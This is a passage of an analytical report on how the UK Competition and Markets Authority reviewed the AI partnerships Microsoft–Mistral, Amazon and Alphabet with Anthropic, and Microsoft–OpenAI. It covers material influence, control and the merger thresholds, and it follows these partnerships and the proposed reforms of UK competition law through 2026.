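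Mistral did not depend on Microsoft in this sense. Microsoft supplied a "relatively modest" proportion of its contracted compute, and Mistral also offered its models through Amazon, the data company Snowflake and its own platform. Mistral did not need Microsoft's consent for its business decisions, and Microsoft had no board seat or special voting rights. The technology policy think tank ITIF had argued in its *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership* (2024) that the deal did not meet the legal criteria for a merger. Eight days later, on 17 May, the CMA reached the same conclusion. It had formally opened the inquiry only the day before, according to its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), but had been gathering evidence since at least March.

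The news service MLex argued in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* that the test was so broad that the CMA could only ever catch a handful of the deals that create dependency, and might treat companies in the same industry unequally. The criticism has some merit, since most developers rent compute from a few cloud firms and the CMA chooses which unnotified deals to investigate. But dependency alone does not bring a deal within merger control, because the supplier must also be able to use it to affect the developer's commercial policy.

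### Two investors in Anthropic

The CMA's next two partnership decisions concerned Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The terms of the two partnerships were similar, but the CMA closed the cases for different reasons (for Alphabet, see the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024).

| | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
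| Investment | $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares, and notes convertible into more of them; sums removed |
| Compute | Anthropic's primary cloud provider; percentage removed | Another major provider; percentage removed |
| Right to be consulted on significant business issues | Yes | Yes |
| Material influence | Undecided | No |
| UK turnover above £70 million | No | No |
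| 25% share of supply | No | Undecided |

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's own AI chips and help develop future versions, and gave Amazon a non-exclusive licence to use its models in Amazon's services. The CMA thought the agreements and the consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence, which Amazon denied having. The CMA did not have to decide, because the partnership met neither size test. The CMA said it had tried "various descriptions" of goods and services when looking for a combined share of 25% but did not list them, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search was.

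Under the later hybrid test, Amazon's share of UK cloud services might have been enough by itself, and the CMA would then have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence.

### Why Google did not have material influence

The CMA did reach a view on Alphabet, which it called Google in its decision. Google's shares carried no votes, and its notes could convert only into more non-voting shares. It had no right to appoint anyone to Anthropic's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses some of the directors. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, none of the trustees had ever worked for Google.

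Google had other rights under a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. The letter entitled Google to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such rights can be a means of influence, but noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights and that their interests might differ from Google's. It also considered whether Google's expertise might have given its advice extra weight, but noted that Amazon and other investors had expertise too.

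This argument is reasonable but has limits. Google and Amazon compete in cloud services, so each would presumably like Anthropic to favour its own. But they might well give Anthropic the same advice on other questions, such as whether to build a product that threatened them both.

The CMA then applied the reasoning from the Mistral case. Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, it sold its models directly and through both Amazon and Google, and it continued to raise money from a range of investors. The law firm Weil noted that the CMA
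concentrated on the fact that the compute and distribution agreements were non-exclusive. The CMA said that a supplier could have material influence without an exclusive contract, so it also checked the companies' internal documents. These recorded a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical matters, but did not suggest that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy or that Anthropic was deferring to it.

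The documents are useful evidence, but they cannot settle whether Google had influence over Anthropic, because an investor with influence may have had no reason to use it. The published decision omits the figures that would help most: the size of Google's stake, the amount it invested and the percentage of Anthropic's compute that it supplied. It also omits some of the rights in the side letter, so readers can follow the reasoning but cannot check how dependent Anthropic was on Google.

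We also can't infer much about Amazon from the finding about Google. One reason to think Anthropic did not depend on Google was that it got compute from Amazon, its primary provider. That same fact could suggest that Anthropic depended on Amazon, but the CMA never publicly assessed whether it did.

The CMA left Google's share of supply undecided, though it noted that Google and Anthropic offered two of the world's leading foundation models. Judging by the chatbot figures from the Inflection case, the answer would probably have been close. In March and April 2024, Gemini had 10–20% of UK visits and Claude had 5–10%, a combined 15–30%.

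Both Anthropic decisions describe the position in 2024. The CMA said it had no jurisdiction over Google's partnership "in its current form", so it could look again if a later investment or contract gave Google material influence. As of January 2026, the latest entry on the CMA's case page, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), was the publication of the full decision in December 2024. The CMA redacted Anthropic's 2023 UK turnover from both decisions, but once the company's UK turnover grows past £100 million, any new deal that gives an investor material influence over it will meet the turnover test.

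## Microsoft and OpenAI: when influence becomes control

On 5 March 2025, after a fifteen-month review, the CMA decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The influence alone was not enough for the CMA to act, because Microsoft had gained it with its first investment, $1 billion in July 2019, and the four-month limit for challenging it had long passed.

The CMA had already decided twice not to investigate the partnership. In 2019 its mergers intelligence team saw no reason to, since the industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the team a briefing note about new agreements, which included another $10 billion in investment. The team again decided against an inquiry, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements did not change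 this.

The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control, meaning the ability to determine OpenAI's policy. Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had held material influence all along, but by then this admission did little to harm its position.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 set up a for-profit company, which the non-profit's board controlled. At the start of November 2023 the board had six members: three from outside OpenAI and three OpenAI executives, including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

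On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman to run a new research laboratory. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. The next morning Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would change.

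Microsoft's part in this made the CMA suspect that the company's control over OpenAI had increased, and on 8 December the CMA invited comments on the partnership. It later examined both companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board had dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft and for reasons unrelated to it. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board afterwards. It gave its views on the new directors through Altman, but the CMA found that its role in choosing them was not decisive.

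The CMA also accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help. The staff organised their own petition, but their threat to leave was presumably more credible because Microsoft, which had plenty of money and chips, had promised them jobs. The episode is good evidence that Microsoft could not stop OpenAI's board from making a decision Microsoft disliked, but weaker evidence about whether such a decision could last.

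### Investment and governance

The CMA looked at three possible sources of control, beginning with Microsoft's investment. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was its largest investor, but it had few formal rights. Its voting rights covered little more than the usual protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right. In December 2023 it gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, which it gave up in July 2024.

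Microsoft's practical influence was greater. The CMA found that Microsoft dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior managers and had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The evidence included an August 2023 strategy paper by senior Microsoft managers, but the CMA removed the paper's contents and nearly all the other examples from the published decision.

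In October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and it arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks. The CMA concluded that OpenAI now depended less on Microsoft's money. Microsoft also invested in that round, but the CMA redacted the amount, so outsiders cannot compare its contribution with the other investors'. The non-profit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent, which the CMA thought might mean closer oversight of decisions.

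### Compute

For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute, and OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a way to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. The arrangement had already affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

On 21 January 2025, more than a year into the inquiry, Microsoft announced new terms. It replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to ask Microsoft first but could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. The new terms enabled the Stargate Project, OpenAI's venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, which planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure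 in the United States.

The new terms let OpenAI train models on another supplier's chips, but OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy Azure services. Microsoft remained the only compute supplier for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The terms did little to address one of the CMA's main competition concerns, that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud firms. They mattered to the legal question because they made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but the CMA concluded that compute still gave Microsoft a high degree of influence.

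### The licence and the Apple talks

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept the right to use its own technology. The licence excluded some of that technology, including anything that counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Both companies could sell products based on OpenAI's technology, subject to restrictions, and they shared the revenue.

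The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft could use these terms to decide whom OpenAI worked with. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the firm apparently built its product on OpenAI's API instead. The CMA did not publish what Microsoft said about the proposal.

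Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features into Apple devices. Microsoft later cited the resulting partnership as proof of OpenAI's independence. But the CMA found that Microsoft "seems to have been content" with the deal, so it could have gone ahead even if Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft's other examples are better evidence of independence. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed directly for Microsoft's business customers, and in May 2024 it announced that ChatGPT would work with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's own file storage service.

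### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor even material influence over it, and that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources. In September 2024 it instead described Microsoft's hold over "five critical inputs", and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. The CMA redacted the names of the five inputs and most of what OpenAI said about them.

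OpenAI had an interest in both accounts. At the start, a finding that Microsoft had no influence would have ended the inquiry. By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI was changing its compute terms with Microsoft and preparing to restructure, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. A regulator worried about Microsoft's power could have helped OpenAI in those talks. This is a reason to be cautious about the later account, but not to dismiss it, because the CMA also found support for it in internal documents, including some of Microsoft's.

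### Influence without control

The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own. The CMA did not find that Microsoft could determine those plans. OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by seeking other suppliers of compute, bringing in new investors and making deals with third parties.

There was therefore no new merger, so the CMA had no power to go further. It did not examine whether the partnership met either size test or harmed competition. The CMA said its conclusion "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

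This reasoning may be weakest on the low standard of proof at phase 1. The CMA had found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence through both money and compute, and further influence through the licence. On those findings it could arguably have said that Microsoft *may* have had control. Its conclusion must therefore depend on the examples of OpenAI's independence being strong enough to rule out even that possibility, which is hard to judge because of the redactions. A company can also have control without using it, so a few independent decisions by OpenAI do not prove that Microsoft lacked it. Such decisions are stronger evidence when Microsoft plainly had a reason to object.

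### Judging a partnership that kept changing

The CMA assessed the partnership "in its current form" and gave particular weight to changes Microsoft had announced six weeks before the decision.

The CMA had good reasons to judge the partnership as it currently stood. Under section 23 of the Enterprise Act, the CMA must decide whether a relevant merger situation exists as of the moment just before it would refer the deal to phase 2. A phase 2 inquiry into control that Microsoft no longer had would have been of little use. If regulators ignored improvements, companies would have less reason to make them. Microsoft and OpenAI also could not safely loosen their terms for the inquiry and tighten them again later, because the CMA could review a later move to de facto control.

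The first objection to the CMA's decision is that its reasoning has a gap. The CMA concluded that there had been no change of control because Microsoft "does not currently exercise" de facto control. This does not follow if Microsoft gained control in 2023 and lost it in January 2025. The CMA never explicitly said whether Microsoft had control under the old terms, although its findings about November 2023 suggest that it would have said no.

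The timetable made the problem worse. According to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. Everything before that was preliminary, so the limit of 40 working days had no effect and the companies had more than a year to renegotiate. If the CMA had opened the formal inquiry early in 2024, it would have had to decide while Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier. But it would not have had OpenAI's evidence from September, so it might have reached the same decision with less evidence. The safeguard against tightening the terms again works only if the CMA finds out, and most of the terms that mattered here were confidential.

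### The charge of political pressure

In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. According to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*, the Chancellor removed Bokkerink for not sharing "the strategic direction that this government are taking". The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Pushing ahead*, described the change as a clear message that the CMA had to do more for growth and investment.

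The CMA issued its OpenAI decision about six weeks later. Foxglove, a campaign group that brings legal cases over technology, objected that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then found nothing wrong within weeks of a former Amazon executive's arrival. Foxglove saw the decision as a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the government to weaken the regulator.

Joel Bamford, who signed the decision for the CMA, said that it did not clear the partnership of competition concerns and that merger control had to stay within the limits set by Parliament. The CMA attributed the length of the inquiry to the complexity of the relationship, which had kept changing, as recently as January 2025.

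The timing fits either explanation, because the new chair and the new compute terms both arrived that month. The CMA had also closed the Mistral, Amazon and Alphabet cases for lack of jurisdiction in 2024, under the previous chair, so the result was consistent with its earlier practice. Officials facing a close decision may still have considered what ministers wanted, but no public document shows that they did.

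### The partnership since the decision

The two companies have rewritten their agreement twice since March 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that it was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. Microsoft's holding was worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company, counting everyone's convertible interests as shares. Microsoft (2026) announced the second set of changes on 27 April.

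| | At the CMA's decision, March 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | Over $13 billion invested, with capped returns | Roughly 27% of the company | Still a major shareholder |
| New compute for OpenAI | Microsoft has right of first refusal | That right ends; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains primary cloud partner |
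| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure | Only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud, though products normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with exceptions including AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032 and cover models made after AGI | Not exclusive, to 2032 |

OpenAI had also announced a large partnership with Amazon's cloud business in February 2026 (Neowin, *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*). By April, Microsoft had given up the exclusive rights that had worried the CMA most. A finding of de facto control is therefore harder to reach now than in March 2025. The change also lends some support to the CMA's view that OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft, though it cannot show how much control Microsoft had in 2023.

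Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is some evidence of control, but it is weak, because a stake that size normally indicates only material influence, which the CMA had already found.

The two companies still depend on each other commercially. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. The question in merger law is whether Microsoft can steer OpenAI, but a customer that large may also have some power over Microsoft.

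As of June 2026 the CMA had not reopened the case. It has turned instead to Microsoft's own products. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the CMA was looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at the position of Copilot's rivals. According to *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026), the CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December, expects to decide in 2027, and may then take up other subjects, including AI features.

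This is still a proposal, and it is not a review of the partnership. But the CMA had worried that Microsoft might use OpenAI's models to strengthen its position in office software, and under these powers it could regulate Microsoft's conduct there without proving that Microsoft controls another company.

### Changes to the merger tests

The higher turnover threshold and the hybrid test have been in force since January 2025. The CMA revised its guidance on jurisdiction in October 2025, and Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* says the revision added some clarity. Guidance explains how the CMA intends to use its discretion but does not change the law.

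In January 2026 the government proposed legislation to narrow that discretion. When assessing material influence, the CMA would be able to consider only shareholdings or votes, board representation, strategic vetoes, access to confidential strategic information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements, according to Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*. For the share of supply test, it would be able to measure shares only by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* reports that this test gave the CMA jurisdiction in more than three-quarters of phase 1 cases over three years.

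The government included a Competition Reform Bill in its legislative programme on 13 May 2026 but had not yet published the text. Norton Rose Fulbright expected the bill to limit the factors for de facto control as well. In mid-2026 the government was still considering the two lists, according to Akin's *Q2 2026* (2026), and neither was law.

The lists would probably have made little difference to the AI cases. Macfarlanes concluded that the CMA would still have had grounds to open its partnership inquiries, because "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements" is such a wide category. It would cover Microsoft's compute contract and its licence. The Inflection case is less certain, because the CMA relied on visits to chatbots' websites. Visits are not on the proposed list, so the CMA would have had to argue that they are a measure of quantity.

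The proposals could matter more for who makes the decisions. The CMA's board or its committees would decide in-depth merger cases instead of an independent panel, and Macfarlanes warned that this could expose the CMA to more pressure from ministers. The government has promised safeguards to keep the decisions independent. The CMA welcomed the package as a set of refinements and said anything more sweeping was unnecessary. The change in decision-makers would not have affected the OpenAI decision, which CMA officials took at phase 1.
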